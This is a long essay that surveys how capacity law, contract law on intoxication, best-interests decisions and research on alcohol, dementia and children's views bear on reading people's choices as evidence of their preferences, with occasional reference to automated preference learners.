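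Some of this may be proper because, as Boyle argues, a strange choice can be legitimate evidence of failed reasoning. The Court of Appeal has also treated a person's sensible decisions as relevant evidence.

Arthur's plan to sell his £400,000 house for £250,000 shows the strength and limits of this argument. To use invented figures, suppose that one in ten sellers like him cannot understand a house sale, and that they are four times as likely as the rest to accept such a low price. The price then raises the probability that Arthur cannot understand the sale from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent, so the social worker should ask him about it. If he can explain both prices and gives as his reason that the neighbour nursed his wife, the low price is no longer much reason to doubt that he understands the sale.

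An assessor who still counts the price against Arthur after those answers is judging the sale rather than his reasoning. Boyle thinks that no assessor can exclude such judgments completely, and that the law should try to control them instead of denying that they happen. That seems realistic, but it also means that a finding of incapacity partly reflects which choices assessors found odd, so a learner that relied on such findings would tend to discount unusual tastes.

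### Should the standard rise with the stakes?

Many assessors openly let the consequences of a decision affect how much ability they require. In 1982 an American presidential commission on medical ethics endorsed what became known as a sliding scale, under which a patient needs less capacity when little is at stake. English courts have long taken a similar view. This approach is attractive because it lets people with limited abilities keep control of everyday matters, while others can step in before a disaster.

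In *Risk and Capacity*, Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin distinguish three ways a capacity assessment might change as the risk rises. The assessor might require more ability from the person, demand more evidence of that ability, or put more time and expertise into the assessment.

The version that requires more ability for riskier choices has the odd result that a woman might have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. If the treatment is safe and her illness is dangerous, refusing is much riskier than accepting. The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that both answers require her to compare the same two options. The legal scholar Elyn Saks asked who decides what counts as harm. A Jehovah's Witness may consider a blood transfusion a greater harm than death, but an assessor who does not share her faith will set the standard by his own view of the risk.

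Shipsides and colleagues argue that England's Mental Capacity Act requires the same ability and evidence whatever the risk, but allows a more thorough assessment when more is at stake. This approach avoids both objections, at least in principle, because the woman faces the same standard whichever answer she gives.

A sliding scale that requires more ability for more dangerous choices is easier to defend as a rule about whose decision is binding than as a guide to how much a choice counts as evidence. The danger of refusing treatment may be a reason to make it harder for a patient's refusal to bind her doctors. But it doesn't make her refusal weaker evidence of what she wants, unless people also reason less well when the stakes are high.

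### Errors before the diagnosis

Even an accurate assessor can help only after someone has noticed a problem, and people with dementia may start making financial mistakes years earlier. In *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (2021), Lauren Nicholas and colleagues linked American credit records to the medical claims of more than 80,000 older people who lived alone. Six years before their diagnosis, people who developed dementia were already missing more payments than those who did not. About two and a half years before diagnosis, they were also more likely to have poor credit scores.

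The early differences were very small. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7 per cent of the future patients were behind on a payment, compared with 7.3 per cent of similar people who did not develop dementia. A missed payment at that stage is therefore almost useless for predicting whether a particular person will develop dementia. The difference shows only that some people's financial behaviour changes long before a status test based on diagnosis could apply to them.

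Financial problems become more common as the diagnosis of a memory disorder approaches. Carole Roan Gresenz and colleagues, in *The Financial Consequences of Undiagnosed Memory Disorders* (2024), found that in the year before diagnosis people were about 34 per cent more likely to be behind on credit card payments, and about 17 per cent more likely to be behind on a mortgage, than they would otherwise have been.

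Some of these missed payments are memory lapses rather than bad choices. A woman who forgets her electricity bill has not decided to go without power, and a preference learner should treat her missed payment as a lapse whether or not she is ever diagnosed. A new loan she takes out in the same month is harder to interpret, because it may be a confused decision or a sensible one, and the credit record looks the same in both cases.

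Laboratory studies of people with brain damage test choice more directly. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2007) asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs of options. Those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, contradicted their own preferences more often than healthy people. People with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes performed normally. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (2011), Nathalie Camille and colleagues, including Fellows, found that people with ventromedial damage also broke GARP, the consistency rule from the experiments with juice and chips, more often than others.

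These findings concern groups, and a person with such damage may still have strong and stable preferences about what matters most to her. But the findings suggest a gap in the functional test, which relies heavily on what people can explain in an interview. Someone with this kind of injury might describe two loans accurately and give sensible reasons for preferring one, but choose the other a week later.

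## When does intoxication undo a contract, and what does alcohol do to choices?

Under section 16 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a drunk person can usually undo a contract only if the other party had reason to know that he was too drunk to understand the deal reasonably or to act reasonably in relation to it. A person with mental illness has to show that the other party had reason to know of his condition only if he relies on the second ground, inability to act reasonably. The intoxication defence covers drugs as well as alcohol, and applies whether or not the person took them voluntarily, according to RVCC's textbook chapter *Persons who are Intoxicated*.

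Older American law was less settled. Page wrote in *Nature Of Drunkenness In Contract Law* that to undo a contract, a drinker had to have been unable to understand the transaction at the moment he signed. Another section of his treatise, *Legal Effect Of Intoxication*, records a dispute about whether the other party had to know he was drunk. Williston thought this question rarely arose because, as he wrote in *Drunkards Bargains Voidable*, someone who deals with a drunk man can hardly fail to notice.

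That was a fair assumption when people made contracts face to face, but an online shop usually cannot tell when a customer is drunk. A man who orders a $3,000 sofa online while too drunk to understand what he is buying will probably have no defence under section 16. A preference learner with only his clicks as data would also have little way to tell that he was drunk.

### Two farms

*Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia, shows how hard it is for a drinker to escape a contract even when the two sides meet in person. A. H. Zehmer ran a restaurant and owned a farm of about 472 acres, which he had bought more than ten years earlier for $11,000. On the Saturday before Christmas 1952, W. O. Lucy came into the restaurant with a bottle of whiskey and bet that Zehmer would not take $50,000 for the farm. Zehmer wrote out an agreement on the back of a restaurant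 bill, and he and his wife signed it. He later testified that he had been "high as a Georgia pine" and had only been trying to make Lucy admit that he didn't have the money. When he reread the agreement, he found that he had misspelled "satisfactory" and the name of the farm.

The court ordered Zehmer to sell. It asked whether he had been able to understand the nature and consequences of the document, and his lawyers conceded that he was not too drunk to make a valid contract. The judges thought he had been serious, because the two men had discussed the sale for about forty minutes and Zehmer had rewritten the agreement so that his wife could sign it too. They added that a secret joke would have made no difference, because Lucy reasonably believed that the sale was real.

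Zehmer would probably lose under section 16 as well. Lucy had brought the whiskey, so he may have had reason to know it was affecting Zehmer's judgment. But Zehmer would still have to show that he could not act reasonably, and $50,000 does not look like a foolish price for a farm that had cost him $11,000.

It is harder to tell what Zehmer wanted. He testified that he had turned down about twenty-five offers for the farm, which suggests he wanted to keep it. But Lucy testified that Zehmer had once agreed to sell it for $20,000 and then backed out, and Lucy was now offering two and a half times as much.

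Timothy Ryan, by contrast, won his case in the High Court of Australia, *Blomley v Ryan* (1956). Ryan, in his late seventies, owned Worrah, a grazing property of 3,696 acres in New South Wales. In February 1952 he wrote to an agent that he would want £9 an acre, or about £33,000 in total. He also turned down a neighbour's offer of £8 an acre.

Ryan usually drank most heavily at shearing time. On 20 April 1953, several days into a rum binge, the buyer's father arrived with an agent named Stemm and another bottle of rum. "What is your price today, Tim?" Stemm asked, and Ryan answered £25,000. The next morning Stemm drove him forty miles to a solicitor acting for both sides, and Ryan signed that day. The deposit was £5, instead of the customary local 10 per cent. The buyer could pay most of the price over four years at 4 per cent interest, below the bank rate of 5 per cent.

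The trial judge valued the land at £33,444. He found that by the time Ryan reached the solicitor's office he had recovered enough to know that he was selling Worrah, and so did not entirely lack the capacity to make a contract. But the judge was convinced that Ryan would have refused these terms once sober, and thought that Stemm had hurried because he feared this. He therefore set the sale aside as an unconscionable bargain, meaning one in which a party takes unfair advantage of someone badly placed to protect his own interests. The High Court upheld the decision by two votes to one.

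Justice Fullagar, in the majority, warned that drunkenness alone was not enough, because otherwise a man could escape any contract by proving that he was "in liquor" when he made it. If a buyer knew that drink had seriously affected the seller's judgment, he said, a court would generally refuse to order the sale to go ahead, but the buyer could still sue for damages. The court might cancel the contract altogether if the buyer had drawn the seller into drinking or had taken real advantage of his condition.

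Justice Kitto dissented, and some of the evidence he relied on counts against Ryan. A neighbour testified that Ryan had offered him Worrah for about £25,000 on 15 April, which Kitto placed just before the binge. The trial judge doubted that this was a firm offer. According to the buyer's witnesses, Ryan was quite shrewd on the day he agreed the price. He delayed the handover until August to spread his income over two tax years, refused to include fifty cattle because he had promised them to someone else, and asked for his own solicitor to draw up the contract.

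Ryan's signature covered several choices, and some are better evidence of what he wanted than others. He had been thinking about selling for more than a year, so drink probably had little to do with his wish to sell. The August handover also suited him. It is less clear that he wanted the price, which was about a quarter below what he had asked for in writing when sober. A court that cancelled the sale had to cancel all of it, but an observer could believe that Ryan wanted to sell Worrah and still doubt that he wanted to sell it for £25,000.

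### The morning after

Someone who wants to cancel a contract he made while drunk must do so promptly once sober. According to RVCC, he must also refund what he received, except for anything he squandered while drunk. If he sold his guitar for $300 and spent $180 of it on alcohol that night, he might get the guitar back for $120.

Someone who made a contract while drunk may confirm it by waiting too long to reject it or by behaving as though it stands. The South Dakota farmer lost his defence by paying interest on his son's note. In the English case of *Matthews v Baxter* (1873), a buyer bid for property at an auction while drunk, and the court held him to the purchase because he had confirmed it when sober before changing his mind.

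Ryan took three months to repudiate his contract. By then he had bought another property to live in and had let the buyer's side put some animals on Worrah. The High Court of Australia excused the delay because he had only a hazy memory of the deal and did not see a copy of the contract until early July. Once he had seen a lawyer, he acted quickly.

Requiring prompt cancellation also makes a cancellation more informative. Suppose a man buys shares while drunk on Friday night. If he had a year to cancel, he could keep them if they rose and return them if they fell, so his decision would mostly reflect the stock market. If he has to decide on Saturday, his decision is better evidence of whether he wanted the shares in the first place. It is therefore also better evidence than a teenager's decision to cancel a truck purchase nine months later, after the engine broke. Silence on Saturday would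 be weaker evidence than a cancellation, as it is for a former minor, especially if the man does not remember the purchase.

### How drink differs from youth and dementia

A drunk person can usually review his choice sober within a day. A fourteen-year-old must wait years to review a purchase as an adult, and a woman with advancing dementia may never be better able to judge than when she signed. An observer can also compare a drinker's drunk choices with his sober ones. Ryan's letter about £9 an acre, for example, shows what he asked for the same land when he was sober.

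Intoxication also has no natural threshold. A person turns eighteen on a particular day, but drunkenness ranges from mild cheerfulness to unconsciousness, and he may pass through several stages in one evening. Driving laws set a limit on blood alcohol, but contract law has none, so a court has to reconstruct the person's state of mind from witnesses, who may disagree. The solicitor who saw Ryan on the day he signed thought he was definitely sober, while the agent's own manager thought he looked older and sicker than ever before.

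Most drinkers also choose to drink, which makes courts less sympathetic. A drunk person usually remains liable for crimes and for torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist cannot defend himself by saying he was too drunk to see her. Many legal systems make a limited exception for crimes that require a specific intention, such as to kill, because a very drunk person may not have formed it.

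Williston's treatise quotes a judge who asked why drunkenness should excuse a man from his contracts when it does not excuse him from his crimes. One good answer is that a cyclist hit by a drunk driver could do nothing about the driver's condition, whereas a car dealer who sees that his customer is drunk can tell him to come back tomorrow. This would also explain why section 16 protects a dealer who had no reason to know that the customer was drunk. But this argument is about who should bear a loss, and it has little to do with what anyone wanted. For example, the driver has to pay the cyclist even though nobody thinks he wanted to hit her.

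### Three things alcohol might do

A man might buy drinks for strangers every Friday and regret it the next day for at least three reasons. He might be making random errors, such as losing count of the rounds. Alcohol might push him towards immediate rewards, so that he weighs tonight's fun too heavily against next week's rent. Or it might change what he wants, so that he really cares more about strangers while he is drunk.

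These effects should change his choices in different ways. Random errors would make them contradict one another more often. A push towards immediate rewards would show up mainly when one option's reward comes sooner than another's. While sober, he might pay to protect himself from that push. A change in what he wants could affect choices that involve no delay, and those choices might be consistent with one another.

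### Drinkers who pass the consistency test

Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013) measured the blood alcohol of customers in a bar and tested whether their choices obeyed GARP, the consistency rule that many seven-year-olds broke when choosing between juice and chips. They also tested the independence axiom, a rule about gambles. If someone prefers a ticket for one lottery to a ticket for another, she should still prefer it when a coin toss decides whether she gets her chosen ticket or nothing.

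People whose blood alcohol was well above the legal limit for driving broke both rules about as often as sober people did. This is evidence against the idea that alcohol mainly adds random error, at least for fairly simple choices and at the levels people reach in a bar. But the customers chose how much to drink, so those who drank most may have been people who cope well with alcohol. The results also leave out anyone who was too drunk to take part.

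A person can also pass the test with a steady bias, like the girl who always bought the most expensive acne cream. If alcohol made a man favour immediate pleasure all evening, his choices could still fit one ranking, though perhaps not the one he has when sober.

### Paying rickshaw drivers to stay sober

*Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) tested for this kind of bias by changing how much people drank. The study recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, all men who reported drinking roughly three to nine standard drinks a day. For three weeks, each man could visit a study office every evening except Sunday, take a breath test and put up to 200 rupees in a savings box. At the end he would get his savings back plus a bonus of 10 or 20 per cent, a very good return for such a short time.

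After four days, Schilbach randomly divided the men into three groups. They usually earned about 300 rupees a day, so the payments mattered to them.

| Group | Payment per visit | Share of days with a sober visit | Average total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 90 rupees, drunk or sober | 39% | 306 rupees |
| Paid for sobriety | 60 rupees, or 120 if sober | about 12 points higher | 446 rupees |
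| Offered a choice | Paid for sobriety for three days, then a weekly choice between that and a fixed payment | about 14 points higher | 505 rupees |

The men who could earn more by staying sober mostly postponed their drinking until after the visit. They had only about 0.3 fewer drinks a day than the control group, which averaged 5.65, and the difference could have been due to chance. They did not clearly work or earn more either. Yet after adjusting for what the study paid each man, Schilbach estimated that offering sobriety payments raised savings by 57 per cent.

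Some of this increase came from the men having more money to save, since they spent slightly less on alcohol and may have earned slightly more. Schilbach used a small lottery to estimate how much of any extra money they would save, and calculated that having more money explained less than a quarter of the increase. The rest seems to have come from making the decision in a different state.

He also gave half of the men a savings box that stayed locked until the end of the study. The lock helped men who had no sobriety payments but added little for those who did. We would expect this if alcohol weakened self-control, because a man who can already resist taking money out has less use for a lock. However, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Men paid for sobriety also skipped more visits than the others, and under the most cautious adjustment for the missed visits, the combined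 effect on savings could have been zero. The group offered a choice did not skip more visits than the control group, and its increase in savings held up under the same adjustment.

Ben-David and Bos (2017) found that low-income households in Sweden borrowed and defaulted more when liquor shops extended their opening hours. This fits Schilbach's result but is less direct evidence, because some people may have pawned their belongings to pay for alcohol rather than because they were drunk.

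Laboratory evidence is less uniform. Schilbach notes that alcohol consistently weakens people's ability to hold back a response in computer tasks, but that experiments on choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones have had mixed results. *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol* (2015), an experiment in Milan, compared people who drank alcohol with people who received a placebo and people who had heard nothing about alcohol, and found that the drinkers were more impatient. Overall, there is better evidence that alcohol pushes people towards immediate rewards than that it adds random error to their choices, though much of the evidence of that push comes from one three-week study of heavy drinkers.

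### Would the sober man agree?

A drunk driver who saves nothing may not be making a mistake. He may care less about next month while he is drunk, so his impatience may reflect a temporary change in what he wants. We can't tell from his savings record whether this is so, but some of the drivers' other choices help.

Schilbach asked each man in the group offered a choice whether he would rather keep the sobriety payments for the next week or take a fixed amount. About half preferred the sobriety payments to a fixed 120 rupees a visit, the most they could earn by being sober. About a third preferred them even to a fixed 150 rupees. Those men were giving up at least 30 rupees a visit, about a tenth of a day's income, to make their drinking more expensive.

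This is hard to explain unless the men wanted to drink less during the day than they expected to. Some may have overestimated how much the payments would help them, but on average they predicted their own sobriety fairly accurately. The result supports treating the daytime drinking as a failure of self-control by the men's own standards. It doesn't show that their wishes about next week should always outrank their wishes on the day, which is a normative assumption that breath-test data can't establish.

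The result is also a problem for any rule that discounts only drunk choices. The drivers were still sober when they took the first drink of the day, and they were paying partly to control that choice. A learner that trusted all their sober choices would conclude that they wanted that drink as much as anything else they chose.

Contract law would not have treated most of these men as incapable either. The control group's average blood alcohol at the office was about 0.09 per cent, slightly above the driving limit of 0.08 per cent in most American states. A person at that level can usually understand a loan agreement, and a court would almost certainly enforce it. A court might release someone in Ryan's condition from the agreement, but researchers cannot ethically make volunteers drink for days, so these experiments provide little evidence about choices made in that state.

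### Risk, generosity and a slot machine

If alcohol changes people's preferences in a regular way, it should push them in the same direction from one study to the next. But the evidence is divided on whether it makes people take more risks.

| Study | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro | Bar | Women accepted more risk as their blood alcohol rose, while men did not change |
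| Cortés Aguilar and colleagues | Natural drinking setting | People with higher blood alcohol took less risk overall |
| *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol* | Laboratory | Only minor differences between the groups |
| *Alcohol reduces aversion to ambiguity* | 100 drinkers | People with higher blood alcohol chose unknown odds over known odds more often |

The Milan laboratory experiment gives the clearest evidence about cause, because its researchers controlled who drank. They asked people to name a selling price for each of ten lotteries. Each group's prices averaged between 2.7 and 7.4 per cent below what the lotteries were worth, so no group gave up much to avoid risk. In the field studies, people chose how much to drink, so Cortés Aguilar, Espín and colleagues (2012) may have found that cautious people drink more, not that drink makes people cautious. *Alcohol reduces aversion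 to ambiguity* has the same problem, and it measured willingness to bet on unknown odds, which is not quite the same as willingness to take a known risk.

Results on generosity conflict more directly. The Milan drinkers gave less to others than the sober participants did. *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making* (Bregu, Deck and colleagues, 2016) also reports a controlled laboratory experiment, but its drinkers gave more away and cooperated more. Neither result would justify a general correction for drunken generosity, so a learner still could not tell whether the man who buys drinks for strangers is being more or less generous than usual.

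One possible explanation is that alcohol narrows attention, an effect psychologists call alcohol myopia. In this theory, a drunk person responds strongly to whatever is simple and obvious and neglects what is remote or complicated. The obvious thing is often, but not always, an immediate pleasure, which would explain the drivers' savings.

Wagner, Sevincer and colleagues (2018) tested this by making the poor odds of a gamble hard to miss. Drunk participants then gambled less riskily than both sober participants and drunk participants who had not had the odds pointed out. Eye-tracking showed that the drunk participants paid more attention to the poor odds. When the researchers repeated the test with a slot machine in a bar and made the low chances obvious, the customers who had drunk most gave up soonest.

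If this account is right, no fixed discount for drunkenness will work well, because the same amount of alcohol can make a person reckless or cautious depending on what is in front of them. It also strengthens the case for considering the other party's conduct. Stemm asked Ryan for a price and then hurried him to a solicitor's office. If Stemm had first shown Ryan his own letter asking for £9 an acre, Ryan might have given a different answer, even after the rum.

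## What weight does the law give to choices it will not enforce?

A court can cancel a contract without asking how much the signature revealed about the signer. After the High Court of Australia set aside Timothy Ryan's sale of Worrah, he could decide for himself what to do with the land. But if a man with advanced dementia needs somewhere to live, or a surgeon wants to operate on him, someone else has to decide for him, and what he says he wants is often the best information they have. Several legal rules therefore deal with how much weight to give a choice that is not legally binding.

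### A will in a Bible

In England and Wales, anyone who decides for an adult without mental capacity must act in that person's best interests. Section 4(6) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any they wrote down while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced them. Bartlett explains that the Law Commission debated whether to aim for the objectively best decision or the one the person would have made, and settled on a mixture. The person's wishes are central but not decisive, and the Act does not fix how much weight they carry.

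39 Essex Chambers' *NT v FS & Ors* describes how a court treated a will that had no legal force. F, a 74-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, could not recall his family or his assets, which were worth up to £3.1 million, so the court had to make a will for him. In about 1986 he had handwritten a document headed as his will. Nobody had witnessed it, so it was not valid, although F had probably thought it was. The judge had to consider it as a record of F's wishes, but did not treat it as the starting point.

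The lack of witnesses hardly weakens the document as evidence of F's wishes, since he apparently believed he was disposing of his estate when he wrote it. Its age is a better reason for caution, because people fall out with relatives and make new friends. A will can also look valid and still be weak evidence. The judge in *In Re D (Statutory Will); VAC v JAD and Others*, where there were doubts about a woman's last will, held that the weight of an earlier will depends on the circumstances in which she made it.

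The best-known guidance on weight comes from another case about a will, *In re M; ITW v Z and Others (Statutory Will)*, in 2009. Mr Justice Munby listed five things to consider:

- how far the person falls short of having capacity, because wishes count for more near the borderline
- how strong and consistent the person's views are
- how it might affect the person to know that others are not following her wishes
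- how rational, sensible, responsible and practicable the wishes are
- whether the court can accommodate them within its overall view of her best interests

The first two factors would help anyone trying to find out what a person wants. Someone close to the borderline of capacity probably understands most of what she is accepting or refusing, and a wish she has repeated for a year is unlikely to be a passing mood. The third is mainly about the harm of overruling her, though her distress would also show how much she cares.

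The other two are less useful as evidence of what someone wants. A woman may want to move back into a house just as much after the council has demolished it. Munby called the fifth factor crucial, but it concerns only what the court should do, and a judge can be certain of what someone wants and still refuse it.

Courts weigh these factors without a formula. 39 Essex Chambers notes that the factors have no fixed order of importance and that a single feature may have "magnetic importance" in one case. It also notes that judges have disagreed about whether to start from a presumption in favour of the person's wishes. WTLR's *ADS v DSM & ors* (2017), a law report on another will, states that the weighing is not "a linear or binary exercise".

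### Mr B's foot

In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, Jackson (2015) had to decide whether doctors could amputate a man's foot against his wishes. Mr B was 73, had diabetes and a severely infected foot, and had been mentally ill for half a century. He heard the voices of angels and of the Virgin Mary. Without surgery he would die, probably within a week or two. Surgery might give him about three years, an estimate one doctor called a "very approximate guess".

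The man with gangrene in *Re C* refused an amputation and won his case because he had capacity, but Mr B lacked it. Mr B thought his leg would heal if the staff looked after it properly and let him walk on it, and he became agitated and ended the conversation whenever anyone tried to discuss his options.

The hospital's lawyer argued that the views of a person without capacity deserve less weight in principle. The judge, Jackson, accepted this only in the sense that a capable patient's refusal settles the matter. He held that once someone lacks capacity, there is no theoretical limit to how much or how little their wishes can count, and that applying "any automatic discount" would be wrong.

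Jackson did not work through Munby's list, but his findings bear on every item in it.

| Factor from *ITW v Z* | Mr B |
|---|---|
| Degree of incapacity | His understanding was limited, and he clearly could not weigh the medical evidence |
| Strength and consistency | He had opposed amputation in the strongest terms for about a year |
| Effect of overruling him | The loss of his foot would continually remind him that others had ignored his wishes |
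| How sensible the wish was | Both the hospital and Mr B's representative accepted that a capable person could reasonably refuse |
| Fit with his best interests | Surgery might give him a few more years, but he could never live in a home of his own again |

The hospital also argued, more narrowly, that Mr B's religious beliefs should be given little weight because they were closely connected to the illness that had taken away his capacity. Jackson agreed that delusions can sometimes justify giving a person's wishes less weight. But Mr B had held these beliefs for so long that they had become part of him, and Jackson thought it as pointless to imagine him without them as to imagine "an unmusical Mozart".

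Jackson refused to authorise the operation, though the doctors could still perform it if Mr B changed his mind. The case was close. The expert psychiatrist had favoured surgery by a very fine margin in his report, but then testified that he did not know where the balance should fall. The Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, also supported surgery by a fine margin.

Mr B's refusal was imperfect evidence of what he wanted, because a man who believes his leg will heal may refuse an operation he would accept if he knew the truth. Jackson visited him in hospital and talked with him for over an hour, and his answers partly removed this doubt. "Even if I'm going to die, I don't want the operation," he said. He also said that he wasn't afraid of death and didn't want to go into a nursing home, because his partner had died in one. These answers would still make sense if he had known that his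 leg would not heal.

They don't remove the doubt completely. Mr B was unafraid partly because the angels had told him he was going to heaven, and a steady delusion can produce steady choices, just as a steady false belief about acne cream can. His refusal is very strong evidence of what he wanted if an observer counts the angels as part of his values, but it carries less weight if the observer counts them as a symptom. Jackson counted them as part of his values. No further record of Mr B's behaviour could have settled that question, so Jackson was making what a designer of preference learners would call a normative assumption.

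The decision also depended on what the treatment would involve. Doctors would have had to sedate Mr B to operate and keep him sedated for some time afterwards. He would then have had to cooperate with rehabilitation that might take up much of the life he had left. If Mr B had needed only a single injection, a judge equally sure of his wishes might have ruled the other way.

A person's values can also favour more treatment than doctors think worthwhile. Inner Temple Library's *There are more things in heaven and earth that are dreamt of* (2025) cites the case of YD, who had been in a prolonged disorder of consciousness since October 2024. Continued treatment was in YD's best interests, even though the medical situation looked hopeless.

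### Will, preference and the "best interpretation"

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the disability convention, wants to abandon the best interests standard for adults altogether. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), it says that decisions should follow a disabled person's own will and preferences. If nobody can work these out after significant efforts, the decision should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

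Mr B could say what he wanted, so his case would hardly have needed this fallback. It matters more for a woman with advanced dementia who no longer speaks, and whose family must choose between a care home with better nursing and one with a garden. If they applied the best-interests test, they might choose the nursing. If they looked for the best interpretation instead, they would consider that she kept an allotment for fifty years and still smiles when someone takes her outside, and might choose the garden.

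This is close to what a preference learner does, though their aims may differ slightly. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, complains that the committee gave little guidance on the new standard and argues that "best" must not be taken to mean "true". The warning matters partly because an interpretation can change the person. If carers decide that a man likes football and take him to a match every week, he may come to like it, and their guess will then look more accurate than it was.

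A person's will and her preferences can also conflict. Martin and colleagues give the example, based on a 1997 case, of a pregnant woman with a severe needle phobia. Her baby was in the breech position, so she agreed to a caesarean as the safest way to deliver it. In the operating theatre she saw the needle and desperately wanted the staff to take it away. They could follow her will, which was to have the baby safely, or her preference at that moment, but not both.

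Before she was faced with a needle, she had said that she wanted the caesarean. Her reaction in the theatre was excellent evidence that she was terrified of needles, but almost no evidence about whether she wanted the operation. An observer who saw only that reaction would wrongly conclude that she did not want it.

By the time of Mr B's case, the Law Commission had proposed a presumption in favour of following a person's known wishes, much as Martin and colleagues had. Jackson was unimpressed because he thought lawyers would simply argue about whether there was a good enough reason to depart from it. They probably would, but under the presumption the hospital would have had to explain why Mr B's refusal should not prevail, instead of treating it as one consideration among many.

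### When contentment counts as consent

Until recently, English law gave no weight to whether a person without capacity was content when deciding if they had been deprived of their liberty. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people from being deprived of their liberty without proper safeguards. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court held that people were confined if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. If they also lacked the capacity to decide where to live, courts treated them as unable to give valid consent. A man in this position was therefore deprived of his liberty whether he loved his care home or kept trying to leave.

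On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled that decision in a reference from Northern Ireland. The health minister there wanted to issue a revised code of practice under which people without capacity could consent to their living arrangements by expressing their wishes and feelings. The seven judges held that he could, and that valid consent under Article 5 is not the same as legal capacity. It may be enough that a person has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can communicate whether she is happy with them, but nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

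A woman's contentment can now have a legal effect even though she cannot validly choose where to live. If she accepts her care home, she may no longer count as deprived of her liberty, in which case she loses the safeguards for people who are. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that intervened in the case, the National Autistic Society, Mencap and Mind, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation".

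The ruling makes it much more important to read people's wishes correctly, which the judges admitted is hard. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* quotes them as noting that some of these people communicate only through sounds or gestures, while others understand the options for their care but cannot weigh them up.

Silence is the hardest thing to interpret. In its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the government warned staff that compliance does not automatically mean consent, and told them to look for sedating medication, fear of the consequences, perceived pressure and a wish not to be a burden. Each of these could keep an unhappy resident quiet. If contented and sedated residents both sit quietly in the lounge, sitting quietly is almost no evidence of contentment. A resident who goes out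 for the day and then asks to go back to the home gives her carers much better evidence.

Under the same guidance, any objection, including trying to leave or pushing staff away, points towards a deprivation of liberty. Treating objections and silence differently is a sensible precaution, because a person wrongly assumed to consent loses her safeguards. It is also mostly sound as a reading of the evidence, because sedation and fear are more likely to hide an objection than to create one. There are exceptions, such as a man who pushes a nurse away because his shoulder hurts but still likes where he lives.

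Courts have not yet worked out how to apply the ruling. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) discusses the first reported case to consider it, *Oxfordshire County Council v P*, in which the judge thought P was "very likely" to be deprived of liberty. The barristers found this hard to reconcile with the ruling, because P seemed to live under fewer relevant restrictions than a woman in *Cheshire West* who, according to the Supreme Court, had not been deprived of her liberty. As of September 2026, the government had not published the further guidance it had promised.

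### Due weight for children

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child who can form a view the right to express it in matters affecting her. Adults must give that view "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". In a 2009 general comment, the committee that monitors the convention set no minimum age and told states not to rely on age alone. It also asked them to recognise the play, drawing, facial expressions and body language through which very young children show what they want.

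The Children Act 1989 similarly requires an English family court deciding where a child should live to consider the child's wishes and feelings in light of her age and understanding. A nine-year-old who has said for two years that she wants to live with her mother cannot decide the matter, but the judge must take her wishes into account.

"Due weight" covers both how well a child's words show what she wants and how far adults should act on them. Maturity matters more to the second. A three-year-old who screams at every swimming lesson almost certainly hates the lessons, but he knows nothing about drowning, so his parents may reasonably keep taking him. A learner that gave his screams less weight because he is three would misjudge his preferences, even if his parents are right to continue the lessons.

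In English law, a child's agreement to medical treatment can become binding once the child understands enough. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), Victoria Gillick challenged government guidance that let doctors give contraceptive advice to girls under sixteen without telling their parents. The House of Lords ruled against her by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to understand fully what the doctor proposes. Lawyers call such a child Gillick competent. Contract law mostly handles minors by status, but this test is functional, so a girl may pass it for a vaccination but not for heart surgery.

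A competent child's refusal has less force than her agreement. In *Re W* (1992), the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to treat a sixteen-year-old girl with anorexia against her will. Lord Donaldson reasoned that a minor's consent is enough to make treatment lawful, but that her refusal does not prevent a court or parent from consenting instead. He added that her refusal is still an important consideration, and becomes more important as she gets older and more mature.

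The difference is hard to justify on evidential grounds. If a fifteen-year-old understands an operation well enough for her consent to show that she wants it, her refusal should be about as good evidence that she doesn't. The rule makes sense mainly as a way of getting children treated. A system that copied it would doubt teenagers only when they disagreed with their doctors.

### Feeds that may not learn from minors

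In 2024, New York and California passed laws that deal directly with automated systems and the behaviour they learn from. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976 bar platforms from showing "addictive feeds" to anyone under eighteen unless a parent consents. The statutes use that term for social media feeds that select posts using information about the user.

Both laws allow some personalisation. Suppose a fourteen-year-old follows three astronomy channels and, one night, spends forty minutes watching videos of car crashes. The platform can show her new posts from the astronomy channels because she asked for them, but it cannot use the forty minutes of crash videos to choose what she sees next.

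| The minor's behaviour | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Watching, lingering on or scrolling past other people's posts | May not shape the feed | May not shape the feed |
| Asking for a particular post or creator | Counts | Counts, but video may not play automatically |
| Asking to block a creator or see less of them | Counts | Counts |
| Searching | Counts for the results of that search | Counts if the platform does not keep the search terms linked to her |
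| Choosing privacy or accessibility settings | Counts | Counts |

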